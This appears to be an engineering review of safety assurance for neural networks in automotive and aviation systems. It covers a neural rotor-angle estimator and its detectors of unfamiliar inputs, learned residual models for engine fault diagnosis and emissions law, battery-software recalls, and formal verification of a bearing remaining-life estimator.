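Scholz and colleagues derived the error tolerance from the motor's speed. They allowed a speed deviation of 2% and a persistence of 10 ms, which presumably means that a larger deviation may last at most 10 ms. At their test motor's top speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute, 2% is 120 revolutions per minute, and the motor turns once in 10 ms.

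They then simulated the control loop with either a constant bias or Gaussian noise added to the position signal. They report that, for loads between 0.0025 and 0.004 newton metres, a bias from −10° to −5° and a noise variance below 0.001 met a 99.5% threshold for acceptable behaviour. They propose a tolerance of ±3° and call it conservative.

The printed bias range does not support this tolerance. It excludes every value from −3° to 3°, so taken literally it would make even a sensor with no bias unacceptable. The second minus sign may be a misprint. A range from −10° to 5° would contain ±3°, with 2° to spare on the positive side. Alternatively, the simulated motor may have had an angle offset that a negative bias cancelled. The acceptable range would then be only 5° wide, or ±2.5° around its centre, and a tolerance of ±3° would be too wide. An assessor would need the speed deviations for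 positive and negative biases at every load to decide between these explanations.

Constant offsets deserve this attention because physical sensors have them too. Ahmed (2017), in *Measurement Offset Fault Detection Logic for PMSM Position Sensor*, warns that an offset in the position signal significantly degrades a motor drive's performance and efficiency.

The noise result is easier to reconcile with the tolerance. If the variance is in radians squared, the standard deviation is 0.032 radians, or 1.8°, and about one estimate in ten is wrong by more than 3°. The simulated speed remained acceptable because the rotor's inertia evens out errors that keep changing sign. Inertia cannot even out a bias, so the duration of an error matters. Scholz and colleagues give a duration only for the speed deviation, not for the angle error that causes it.

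### Seven disturbances and a 95% pass mark

To test the network against this tolerance, they disturbed its inputs in seven ways:

| Disturbance | Range | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.95 to 1.05 | Multiplies the input by this factor |
| Bias | −0.667 to 0.667 | Adds a constant |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0 to 0.0133 | Adds random noise |
| Series shift | 0 to 8 time steps | Shifts currents or voltages in time |
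| Short | −0.1 to 0.1 | Adds a brief error |
| Omission | 1 to 4 time steps | Sets the input to zero in 1% of the data |
| Constant fault | 1 to 8 time steps | Holds the input fixed in 1% of the data |

The ranges for gain, bias and noise come from typical specifications of current sensors. Scholz and colleagues assumed the other four as plausible disturbances.

The network passes if at least 95% of its estimates stay within the tolerance at every disturbance level in the range. The formal definition measures how far a disturbance moves the estimate from its undisturbed value. This could miss an existing error, since an estimate that starts 2.5° wrong and moves another 2.5° would pass with a total error of 5°. The tests instead measured the position error, which is the right quantity for safety.

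More than 95% of estimates were within 3° under gain, noise, short errors, omissions and constant faults. Bias or time shifts could push the network below the pass mark, although Scholz and colleagues say the time shifts they tested were longer than real systems usually have. For bias, they recommend adding offsets to the training data, among other measures, and using a monitor to handle any that remains.

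The results for omissions and constant faults are much weaker evidence than they appear. The test disturbed only 1% of the data, so getting every disturbed sample wrong would have lowered the network's pass rate by only about one percentage point, for example from 97% to 96%. The later detector results suggest that the same applies to the short errors. A useful test would measure the pass rate only on the disturbed samples and, if the network uses past readings, the few samples after each fault.

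### What the other 5% could do

Scholz and colleagues do not state a control rate. If the controller uses 10,000 estimates per second, a common order of magnitude for motor control, a 95% pass rate allows 500 estimates per second, or 1.8 million per hour, to be outside the tolerance.

If these errors are evenly spread, each wrong estimate is followed by 19 that are within tolerance. The rotor's speed hardly changes in the 0.1 ms that a wrong estimate lasts. If the same 500 errors occur in a row, they last 50 ms, or five revolutions at full speed, and the pass rate is still 95%.

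The pass rate also does not measure how large the errors are. In a ten-second test with 100,000 estimates, 500 in a row could be wrong by 90° and the rest exact. The pass rate would be 99.5% and the mean error 0.45°, but the motor would produce no torque for 50 ms. With a load of 0.004 newton metres and an invented but plausible moment of inertia of $5\times10^{-6}$ kg·m², the speed would fall by 2% in 16 ms. After another 10 ms, the deviation would have lasted longer than allowed, with almost half of the bad estimates still to come. The controller would respond to the falling speed by increasing the current, but with a 90° error the extra current would produce no torque.

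A real network's errors are likely to cluster. They may occur at one load, or at the same point in every revolution, which would make the torque pulse 100 times per second. For each combination of speed and load, the test report should therefore give the longest run of estimates outside the tolerance and the largest error in each run.

The 95% figure also fits poorly with the analysis that produced the tolerance. In that analysis, the motor had to behave acceptably in 99.5% of cases, and the simulations did not show that it would if 5% of estimates could be wrong by any amount.

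### Converting the network for the chip

The trained network uses floating-point numbers, while the version for Infineon's AURIX TC4x chip uses fixed-point numbers. Scholz and colleagues divide the conversion into four steps and limit the sum of their errors:

$$E_{\text{import}}+E_{\text{quantisation}}+E_{\text{optimisation}}+E_{\text{code}}\le 1°$$

*Import* converts the model from the training software's format to the one the chip's tools use, which can simplify its structure or slightly alter a layer. *Quantisation* then rounds the weights and intermediate results. In this case the numbers had between 9 and 14 binary digits after the point. With 9 digits, every value is a multiple of 1/512, so rounding an output changes it by at most 0.001, or about 0.06°. The total error is usually larger because rounding in earlier layers carries through to the output. More digits after the point leave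 fewer before it, so a signed 16-bit number with 14 fractional digits can only represent values from −2 to just under 2. A larger intermediate result would overflow or stick at the limit.

*Optimisation* removes operations that no longer have an effect, such as multiplying by 1. *Code generation* turns the result into a program, often using library functions that approximate the exact mathematics. Scholz and colleagues assume that this last step works correctly and do not estimate its error.

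The network outputs a sine and a cosine, so they converted the 1° budget into a distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. For small angles, this distance is the angle in radians:

$$1°\times\frac{\pi}{180°}\approx0.017$$

They also set a limit of $5\times10^{-3}$ on the mean squared error, which is much looser than the budget. If this error is the sum of the squared sine and cosine errors, the limit allows a typical distance of $\sqrt{0.005}\approx0.071$, or about 4°. If it is their average, as software usually calculates it, the limit allows $\sqrt{2\times0.005}=0.1$, or 5.7°. A limit that matched 1° would be about $3\times10^{-4}$ for the sum or $1.5\times10^{-4}$ for the average. A converted network could therefore meet the printed limit with an error larger than the entire 3° tolerance.

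The conversion was far more accurate than either limit required. The measured mean squared error was $2.9\times10^{-6}$, which corresponds to a typical angle error of 0.10° to 0.14°. More than 95% of the output errors were within ±0.005. If both outputs are off by 0.005, the angle is off by about 0.4°.

These figures still do not prove that the conversion error always stays below 1°. With an average this small, up to about 2% of estimates could exceed 1° if the rest were almost exact. Rounding errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, but a rare overflow could produce it. Calculating the worst-case rounding error would show whether the limit always holds.

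The error allowed for conversion also has to fit within the 3° tolerance. If the disturbance tests used the network before conversion, its estimates should have stayed within 2° to leave room for the full 1° allowance, or within about 2.6° to leave room for the measured conversion error of about 0.4°. Scholz and colleagues evaluated the conversion under normal conditions and advise keeping further margin for noise, gain errors and unmodelled conditions.

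### Four detectors of unfamiliar inputs

They compared four detectors for use during operation. Each detector scores every input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. The comparison summarizes an earlier study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, presented in June 2025.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input is from the average of the training data. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), which uses it to monitor a robot, gives the formula as

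$$d_M=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the input, $\mu$ the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which contains the spread of each signal and the correlations between them. Suppose two signals have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The readings (1, 1) have a distance of 1.0, but (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, because the signals normally rise and fall together.

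The *diagonal distance* is a cheaper variant built around the known relationship between this motor's voltages and currents. *Kernel density estimation* instead measures how many training examples lie near the input. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) defines the score as an average over all $n$ training examples $x_i$:

$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)$$

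The function $k$ is largest when the two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, so a low score marks an unfamiliar input. With 20,000 stored examples and 10,000 estimates per second, the chip would have to evaluate $k$ 200 million times per second. The *histogram-based outlier score* avoids this by sorting each signal's training values into bins and counting them. The chip then looks up the bin for each reading, and the score is high when the readings fall in bins with few training values.

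The Mahalanobis distance is poorly suited to a motor's rotating currents. At a steady load, $i_\alpha$ and $i_\beta$ trace a circle around zero, so their mean lies at the centre, where the running motor never operates. If a fault sets all the inputs to zero, the distance is about zero and the detector classifies the loss of every signal as normal. A kernel density estimate can assign a low density to the empty centre of the circle, which allows the detector to flag the fault.

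The table gives the approximate share of all samples that each detector rejected. The first five rows are for the strongest disturbance tested, which in some cases exceeded the ranges above.

| Condition | Desired rejections | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Many | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Gain | Few | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | Many | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
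| Series shift | Many | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Short, omission, constant fault | Few | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Load up to 0.005, no fault | Few | Under 45% | Under 35% | Under 75% | Under 90% |

No detector met the goals for every disturbance. The histogram method did best on bias, the disturbance for which a monitor matters most, but it still accepted about a third of the biased samples. It also rejected up to 90% of samples at normal loads, where the network should be in use.

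Some of the goals are unclear. Scholz and colleagues list gain both among the disturbances that the network tolerates at every level and among those that degrade it. If gain does degrade the network, the histogram method's 83% is a good result instead of a bad one. They also name the diagonal distance as the best detector for Gaussian noise in one passage and the histogram method in another.

The low rejection rates for short errors, omissions and constant faults are a poor measure of the detectors. Only about 1% of the samples were disturbed, so even a perfect detector would have raised the rate by only about one percentage point. Scholz and colleagues accept the missed faults because they consider the network robust to them, but they tested that robustness with the same 1% of disturbed data.

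They also tuned the thresholds separately for each detector and disturbance. On the road, the type of disturbance isn't known in advance, so a controller needs one threshold for all of them, and its results would probably be worse than those in the table.

Some disturbances are inherently hard for these methods to detect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the Mahalanobis distance misses anomalies that leave the overall distribution of values unchanged. One example would be a current signal that repeats an earlier, normal cycle while the voltages still match it. The paper tests a detector that calculates means, spreads and successive differences over a short window of readings. The differences would also reveal a stuck signal.

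Scholz and colleagues conclude that these detectors may not be enough on their own and suggest simpler checks for gain, bias and time shifts. For example, the three coil currents must add up to zero, so an offset in one of the three current sensors makes the sum of their readings nonzero. This check would miss equal gain errors in all three sensors. The MathWorks example measures the current offsets automatically and corrects for them before the readings reach the network. The case covers detection but does not test switching to a fallback estimator.

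### From the test motor to a car

Tests on the small motor show that a network can estimate rotor angle in a controlled setting and that converting it to fixed-point arithmetic adds little error. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that the test motor does not represent a full automotive system and that the network would need retraining and new validation for a larger motor. The loads in their tolerance analysis were very small. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, 0.004 newton metres is 2.5 watts, while the drive motor of an electric car can deliver more than 100 kilowatts.

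Higher speeds leave less time for each estimate. With four pole pairs, a rotor at 6,000 revolutions per minute turns through 3 electrical degrees in 21 microseconds. At 18,000, which some car motors reach, it takes 7 microseconds. The controller can correct for a delay by adding the angle the rotor covers in that time, but only if the delay is predictable.

The same angle error can also matter more in a car. At high speed, controllers often send current along the magnets' field to weaken it, because the induced voltage would otherwise exceed the battery's. Suppose the driver requests no torque and the controller uses 100 A to weaken the field. With an angle error of 3°, about 5 A of that current produces torque, so the motor slightly accelerates or brakes the car. A limit on speed deviation for a lightly loaded bench motor is therefore a poor guide to how much unwanted torque is safe at the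 wheels.

A car also has to start from rest, when there is no induced voltage for the network to use. It therefore needs another source of the angle at low speed and a safe way to switch between that source and the network. The network must also handle the driver's changes of torque. The MathWorks example collects its training data at 1,100 simulated combinations of speed and torque, but only after the currents and voltages have settled, so the data contain no sudden acceleration. *Verification and Deployment of AI-Based Virtual Sensors on Infineon AURIX TC4x* (Gecic and Garcia, 2025) demonstrates a similar virtual sensor on a motor with an adjustable brake, so many more load conditions can be recorded on real hardware.

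The hazards also differ. Jing, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Motor Safety Monitoring Control for Powertrain Control System*, compare the direction of a car motor's torque and rotation with the position of the gear lever, because a motor that turns the wrong way can move the car towards a person or a wall. The chip in the Infineon case is suitable for ASIL D systems, but that rating covers the hardware that runs the network. A carmaker would have to derive a new angle tolerance from the hazards of unwanted torque and wrong direction, which could be well above or below 3°.

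## Detecting faults with a learned model of normal behaviour

Onboard diagnosis uses a neural network to help check the machine, unlike the motor case, where a monitor checks whether the controller should rely on a network. The diagnostic network learns how a healthy machine's signals relate to each other. Software then compares the network's predictions with the sensor readings, so the method works only for signals that the vehicle still measures.

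### From a prediction to an alarm

For example, a network trained on a healthy engine can use other signals to predict the pressure in the intake manifold, which distributes air to the cylinders. If it predicts 80 kPa and the manifold's pressure sensor reads 82 kPa, the residual is 2 kPa. Suppose healthy residuals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 kPa, and the engineer sets the alarm threshold at 4 kPa.

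A sensor that reads 10% too high gives an average residual of 8 kPa when the true pressure is 80 kPa, which is easy to detect. At idle, with a true pressure of 30 kPa, the average residual is only 3 kPa, and about 84% of samples stay below the threshold. The same fault could therefore go undetected in slow traffic but be obvious on a motorway.

A lower threshold would find it sooner but raise more false alarms. Even at four standard deviations, a Gaussian residual exceeds the threshold with a probability of $6.3\times10^{-5}$. At 10 samples per second, that gives

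$$36{,}000\times6.3\times10^{-5}\approx2.3\ \text{false alarms per hour}$$

Waiting for three excessive residuals in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to $36{,}000\times(6.3\times10^{-5})^3$, or about $9\times10^{-9}$ per hour, if the samples were independent. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would together have about three false alarms a year.

But as with a monitor's false rejections, a network's errors tend to last for many samples. Suppose that a residual above the threshold has a 90% chance of still being above it at the next sample. Excessive residuals then come in runs of ten on average, so there are about 0.23 runs per hour, and 81% of them last at least three samples. The software raises a confirmed false alarm about every 5.4 hours, some 20 million times as often as predicted by the calculation that assumes independent errors. To reduce the rate to one false alarm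 per million hours, the software would have to wait for about 118 excessive residuals in a row, which takes almost 12 seconds.

Waiting for consecutive samples also works poorly for small faults. At idle, the faulty pressure sensor exceeds the threshold in only 16% of samples, so three in a row would take about half a minute on average, even with independent noise. A *cumulative sum* test is better suited to this. Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, gives it as

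$$T_t=\max(0,\;T_{t-1}+r_t-\nu)$$

where $r_t$ is the residual and $\nu$ is an allowance for normal error. With $\nu=1.5$, a residual that averages 3 adds 1.5 per sample, so the sum passes a limit of 15 after about a second. In a healthy engine, it keeps falling back to zero. A second sum with the sign of $r_t$ reversed detects readings that are too low. However, a lasting prediction error of more than 1.5 kPa adds up in the same way as a fault, so the engineer has to set $\nu$ and the limit using fault-free recordings that include the conditions in which the network is least accurate.

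### How a learned model can hide a fault

A sensor's own last reading is often the best predictor of its next one, because most signals change little between samples. Training on healthy data therefore tends to give that reading a large weight. Suppose the network has learned

$$\hat y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+0.1\,p_t$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the previous reading and $p_t$ is a correct value calculated from other signals. If the true value is 100 and the sensor reads 110, the prediction is $0.9\times110+0.1\times100=109$. A lasting bias of 10 units leaves a residual of only 1. With a threshold of 4, the bias would have to exceed 40 before the software noticed it.

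If the bias appears suddenly, the first residual is 10, because the previous reading was still correct, and the next is 1. A rule that requires three excessive residuals in a row would discard the only clear sign of the fault. A slow drift would not produce even one large residual.

The designer can avoid this by feeding back the network's previous prediction instead of the sensor's previous reading. The prediction then settles at 100, and the residual shows the full bias of 10. But the network's own errors also carry over from step to step, so healthy residuals are larger and the threshold has to be wider. On healthy recordings, the version that hides the fault will usually look more accurate. Engineers therefore have to choose between models by injecting faults and measuring how much of each fault remains in the residual.

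### Locating the fault

A single residual can reveal that something is wrong without showing which part has failed. To locate the fault, which engineers call *fault isolation*, the software needs several residuals that depend on different sensors. Suppose network A predicts manifold pressure from throttle position and engine speed, network B predicts air flow from the same two signals, and network C predicts manifold pressure from air flow and speed. A sensor fault should then affect these residuals:

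| Faulty sensor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold pressure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Air flow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Throttle position | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engine speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If A and B raise alarms, either the throttle sensor or the speed sensor could be faulty. The speed sensor remains a candidate even if C raises no alarm, because the fault may be too small for C to detect. But if the throttle sensor has failed and C raises a false alarm as well, only a speed sensor fault fits all three alarms, and the workshop replaces the wrong part. A false alarm can therefore rule out the true fault, while a missed alarm leaves it among the candidates. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for treating false alarms as especially harmful.

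The table also assumes that a faulty sensor affects only the networks that use it. In a running engine, the controller may act on the faulty reading and move the engine into a state missing from the training data. The networks that do not use the sensor can then be wrong too.

Recordings of faults are scarce, which makes it hard to use the alternative method of training a classifier on examples of each fault. Pill, Jung and colleagues explain in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that companies often keep their data confidential and that healthy samples far outnumber faulty ones. Nobody can deliberately record dangerous faults in an experimental rocket engine, because the engine might be destroyed. Its developers offer a simulator with errors below 10%, but if a fault changes a reading by 5%, that change could be smaller than the simulator's error.

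A classifier also has to recognise when a fault belongs to none of its known types. Residuals have an advantage here because their networks can be trained on healthy data alone, and the pattern of alarms can point to a part whose failure nobody has recorded. Jung's *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) reports that this approach worked in a case study without any training data from faults.

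### Networks built around an engine's structure

Jung used the physical equations for the air path of a car engine to decide which signals each network should receive. The model has 94 equations and 90 unknowns, so some equations can serve as checks. Software searched for the smallest groups with exactly one more equation than unknowns. Each group can produce a residual, because all but one of its equations determine the unknowns and the last one tests the result.

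The search found 144 groups. Jung used those that could calculate forward in time and predict one of two pressure sensors or the air-flow sensor. The equations determine which quantities influence which, and small networks learn the functions $g$ and $h$ that connect them:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+T\,g(x_t,u_t),\qquad r_t=y_t-h(x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ contains internal states such as pressures, $u_t$ contains the input signals, and $T$ is the time between samples. The reading of the sensor under test, $y_t$, appears only in the residual, so the network cannot copy it.

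Jung trained the networks on 19 fault-free stretches of 600 samples each, less than ten minutes of driving in total. For the tests, he changed sensor readings by up to 20% in the engine controller while the engine ran, so the controller reacted to the faults. Each residual responded most strongly to a fault in the sensor it predicted, but three residuals hardly responded to air-flow faults of any size. The residuals separated most fault types, but a leak in the intake manifold looked much like a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor. Cumulative sums of the residuals revealed some faults that were barely visible in single samples. Jung presents the results as curves and does not report how many false alarms occurred per hour.

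The residuals also had small offsets, probably because the networks started with wrong internal states. Jung suggests computing the median residual over the first moments of each recording and subtracting it, provided there is no fault at the start. In a customer's car, this correction could hide a sensor fault that was already present when the driver started the engine.

Mohammadi and colleagues added two safeguards to networks of this kind. They trained an ensemble whose members predict both a value and its likely variance. The threshold adapts to the resulting standard deviation $\hat\sigma$:

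$$|r|>2.576\,\hat\sigma$$

If the errors are Gaussian, the factor gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per sample. The software also ignores a residual when the ensemble members' predictions differ too much, since this suggests unfamiliar conditions.

The method was tested on a simulated pair of water tanks, a truck's exhaust-cleaning system and a car engine. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of healthy samples that triggered a false alarm, and the second is the average share of faulty samples for which "no fault" remained a possible diagnosis.

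| System | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold | Adaptive threshold, unfamiliar samples ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% / 14.2% | 1.2% / 15.1% | 1.2% / 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% / 36.5% | 3.8% / 47.9% | 3.7% / 50.9% |
| Car engine | 2.5% / 34.6% | 0.5% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 38.4% |

The adaptive threshold accounts for almost all of the reduction in false alarms on healthy machines. Ignoring unfamiliar samples hardly reduced false alarms further and caused the system to miss more faults, but it helped locate faults. In the water tanks, alarms from residuals that should not have reacted to a fault fell from 9.1% to 2.2%, but missed alarms from residuals that should have reacted rose from 23.0% to 43.8%.

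A fault can itself make the signals unfamiliar, so the software may discard evidence of that fault. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the balance depends on the data. A safer design would report a long series of ignored samples as a possible fault instead of treating it as no result.

Even the engine's false-alarm rate of 0.5% means about 360 false-alarm samples per hour at 20 samples per second, so the system must still confirm alarms over time. Mohammadi and colleagues did not use detection time as a main measure because it depends on how the software processes the alarms.

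### What happened in unfamiliar driving

*The LiU-ICE Benchmark* (Jung, Frisk and Krysander, 2024) provides a common test for such methods, based on a Volvo engine. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares six diagnosis systems on this test. The teams that built the systems received four hours of training data from one fault-free drive and seven drives with faults. The final test used 17 other drives, with fault sizes missing from the training data. The table shows four of the six results. The last column counts only samples at which the system had correctly detected a fault.

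| Main method | False alarms | Faults detected | Correct fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small regression models | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Neuro-fuzzy models | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| Small neural networks with classifiers | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Autoencoders | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

The system that was best at locating faults came from a team at the University of Bergamo and used no neural network. The team fitted four short equations to the signals and updated their coefficients continuously. A change in certain coefficients indicated a fault. Jung and colleagues think most false alarms came from changes in air pressure and temperature between drives, and they cite the Bergamo approach as one way to make a system less sensitive to such changes.

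Incomplete fault data can mislead a classifier, as happened with the system of small neural networks from Warsaw University of Technology. In the training drives, the faulty manifold pressure sensor always read too low. When it read too high in the test, the system often detected the fault but named the wrong part. The developer repeated the training ten times, and the results differed considerably. An earlier attempt to locate faults from the engine's equations alone failed because feedback and connections between components made every candidate model sensitive to every fault.

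A second competition in 2025 tested whether the methods would work in a different kind of driving. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues) describes the winning system. It uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the signals into a few numbers and reconstructs the signals from them, on the assumption that it will reconstruct faulty signals poorly. The system reports a fault once 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds look abnormal, and the alarm stays on until the end of the drive.

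On the data supplied to the teams, the system detected 87% of faulty samples with no false alarms. But a fault began about two minutes into each of the 23 drives, so the evaluation included only about 46 minutes of healthy driving. By the rule for tests without failures, that is too little to rule out a rate of almost four false alarms per hour. Coursey and colleagues had also used most of these drives to tune the system. Waiting for confirmation badly delayed some alarms, and the system reported a 4 mm leak only in the last 14% of the faulty period.

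The system won by more than ten points despite frequent false alarms. In the final test, with city driving, its false-alarm rate averaged 52.6%, and in healthy driving it was 91.3%. It detected every faulty sample, but this means little because the alarm was on most of the time. When it detected a fault, it gave the correct type an average probability of 66.2%.

Coursey and colleagues suggest letting the autoencoder keep learning so that it adapts to new conditions. That could reduce false alarms, but the network may also learn to treat a slowly clogging filter as normal. Recording more kinds of driving with a healthy vehicle before release avoids this problem.

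*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) compares methods for locating sensor faults in a 12-litre engine. It uses measurements at 217 steady operating points, with errors added to one sensor's readings at a time. The data do not include the time between measurements, so they cannot show how quickly a monitor would react on the road or how many false alarms it would raise per hour.

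### What diagnostics law requires

For emission systems, the law sets many of the requirements for a monitor. The California Air Resources Board's section 1968.2 requires a car's onboard computer to monitor these systems for the actual life of the vehicle. When the computer detects a malfunction, it must switch on a warning light and store a code that identifies the problem. The related enforcement rule, available on Justia, gives 1.5 times the emission standard as an example of a malfunction limit. Engineers have to work out how large a fault must be to push emissions over such a limit. For example, if emissions stay below the limit with a 4 mm leak but exceed it with a 6 mm leak, the monitor has to detect the 6 mm leak.

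DieselNet's *USA* summarises the conditions for monitoring. A monitor must avoid both false passes and false indications of malfunctions. It must also run in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to encounter, and during the official emissions test cycle. Regulators measure how often it runs with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{number of monitoring events}}{\text{number of driving events}}$$

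A neural monitor that ignores unfamiliar samples may not complete its check on every drive. If it can do so in only 20 of 100 drives, its ratio of completed checks to drives is 0.2, however accurate those checks are. Narrowing the operating domain to prevent false alarms can therefore make a monitor fall below the required ratio.

The federal rule for heavy vehicles, reproduced by J. J. Keller, lists the malfunctions that the onboard diagnostic system must detect but does not require a separate monitor for each. One network could therefore check for several malfunctions, if tests show that the system finds every one on the list. The rule is meant to limit emissions, so meeting it does not show that a monitor reacts fast enough to prevent an injury.

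### Battery software that missed defects

Recalls provide some evidence of how diagnostic software performs in customers' cars. The published accounts below do not identify the software as a neural network, but the same problems would arise with a learned monitor.

In December 2024, Ford recalled plug-in hybrids whose battery cells could develop an internal short circuit. The remedy was software meant to detect abnormal cells and stop charging before a short circuit occurred. Dealership Guy News (2025) reports that between July and November 2025, Ford recorded seven battery fires in European vehicles that already had the update. Ford then recalled 20,558 vehicles in the United States again. AutoGuide's *The High Voltage Battery May Catch Fire In These Popular Ford Hybrids*, citing documents posted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that Ford said the update did not catch every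 defective cell in time.

The software's miss rate cannot be calculated from the seven fires, because the reports do not include the number of defective cells it caught. Ford estimated that about 1% of the recalled US vehicles, or roughly 200, had the defect. A monitor that found 95% of them would still miss about ten. If it also raised a false alarm in 1% of the healthy vehicles, it would flag about as many healthy vehicles as defective ones.

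Such software can still be useful. Volkswagen recalled 43,881 ID.4 electric cars that lacked software for detecting unusual self-discharge in the battery. Volkswagen says this software could have prevented at least three fires, according to AutoGuide's *Volkswagen Recalling 44,000 Electric Vehicles For Battery Fire Risks*.

General Motors recalled Chevrolet Bolts because of a fire risk when the battery was fully or almost fully charged, and the repair included diagnostic software. A later recall covered 72 cars in which the software may have been installed incorrectly and so might not detect defective battery modules (NHTSA summary in Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2020*, 2024). Another covered 107 cars in which the installation may have failed altogether (Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2022*, 2024). Tests of the detection method could not have found either problem, so the workshop also has to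 confirm that each car is running the correct software.

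## Verifying a neural estimator of remaining bearing life

Engineers can test a fault monitor in minutes by injecting a fault, but testing an estimate of *remaining useful life* can take years because nobody knows the true value until the component has failed. Remaining useful life is the operating time left before a component no longer meets its requirement. Few components in aviation run to failure, because airlines deliberately replace safety-critical parts early. The data that do exist are scattered, and *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (El Mir, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that manufacturers, airlines and repair shops are often unwilling to share theirs.

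### Why the two directions of error need separate limits

Suppose a mechanic removes a working bearing after 5,000 flight hours. At 4,000 hours, it must have had at least 1,000 hours left. If the network estimated 600 hours then, its estimate was at least 400 hours too low. If it estimated 3,000 hours, nobody can tell whether it was right. Records of early replacements can therefore reveal underestimates but not overestimates, which are the dangerous ones. A test rig can run the removed bearing until it fails, but the loads on the rig may differ from those in the aircraft.

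Under a hypothetical maintenance rule, an airline checks the estimate every 100 flight hours and replaces the bearing if the estimate is below 250 hours. The dangerous case is a bearing with less than 100 hours left and an estimate of 250 or more, because it stays in the aircraft and fails before the next check. The safety requirement is therefore that the estimate shall be below 250 hours whenever the true remaining life is below 100. Overestimating a new bearing's life by 1,000 hours doesn't violate this requirement, because the airline would keep the bearing in service anyway.

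Underestimates cost money because the airline replaces bearings too early. If the estimate can be 150 hours too low, the airline may scrap a bearing that has almost 400 hours left. The limit on underestimates depends on the price of bearings and the cost of time on the ground. Root-mean-square error weights overestimates and underestimates equally and cannot show whether the estimator stays within either limit.

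Bearing fatigue is a real safety concern in helicopters. The *G-VSKP Safety Recommendation Document*, from a UK helicopter accident investigation, makes eight recommendations to EASA about weaknesses in its rules for large helicopters. Their subjects include premature fatigue in bearings and life limits for critical parts.

### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace published the report of their joint project, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), in April 2023. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. The project tried them on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment.

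The network is convolutional, so it slides small sets of weights along the recorded signals to find patterns wherever they occur in time. According to Ladner and colleagues, such an estimator typically receives measurements from several sensors over a window of time steps, and may also receive the flight phase, mission and environment. Collins has released three versions, which have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 input numbers per estimate. For example, 20 signals over 40 time steps make 800 inputs. These networks are much larger than the fuel-injection estimator, which has 32 hidden units.

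EASA states that the estimator's output is used for maintenance on the ground, which keeps the criticality low as long as other protection remains. *Uncertainties and Risk Management for Certification of Machine Learning for Landing Gear* (El Mir, 2022) reproduces two predictive-maintenance cases from an SAE International document that rates their safety concerns as minimal. The rating assumes that mechanics follow existing procedures and still carry out required scheduled maintenance, so an overestimate of remaining life would leave the aircraft no less protected than before.

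That assumption conflicts with one of the reasons for building the estimator. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, Collins says the application could allow airlines to extend or eliminate inspection periods and could inform pilots about the health of components in flight. If an airline skips an inspection because the network overestimates a bearing's remaining life, it loses a safeguard. Using the network this way would require a new hazard analysis and probably stronger evidence.

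*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides by Darren Cofer of Collins, outlines two ways to start certifying neural networks in aviation. For a function at level D, the developer could rely mainly on tests against its requirements, along with descriptions of the operating domain, the datasets and the architecture. Networks with a few well-defined scalar inputs could in principle reach higher levels if the developer can justify the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. An estimator with at least 400 inputs hardly counts as having a few, so its approval depends on its criticality staying low.

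According to EASA, the project addressed its learning-assurance objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to a similar network, and a trained model is stable if small changes in its input lead to a similar output. Proofs about one set of weights support only the objective on the trained model. EASA says the project also produced evidence on data quality, robustness and intended behaviour, among other topics, with statistical methods supplementing the proofs.

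### The properties as formulas

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) turned the estimator's requirements into mathematical properties. The benchmark Collins derived from the same application has three types of property.

*Stability* limits how far noise can move the estimate. It has nothing to do with the stability of a control loop. If $x$ is a recorded input and $S$ is the set of readings that noise may disturb, the property can be written as

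$$|f(z)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever}\quad |z_i-x_i|\le\delta|x_i|\ \text{for } i\in S,\quad z_i=x_i\ \text{for } i\notin S$$

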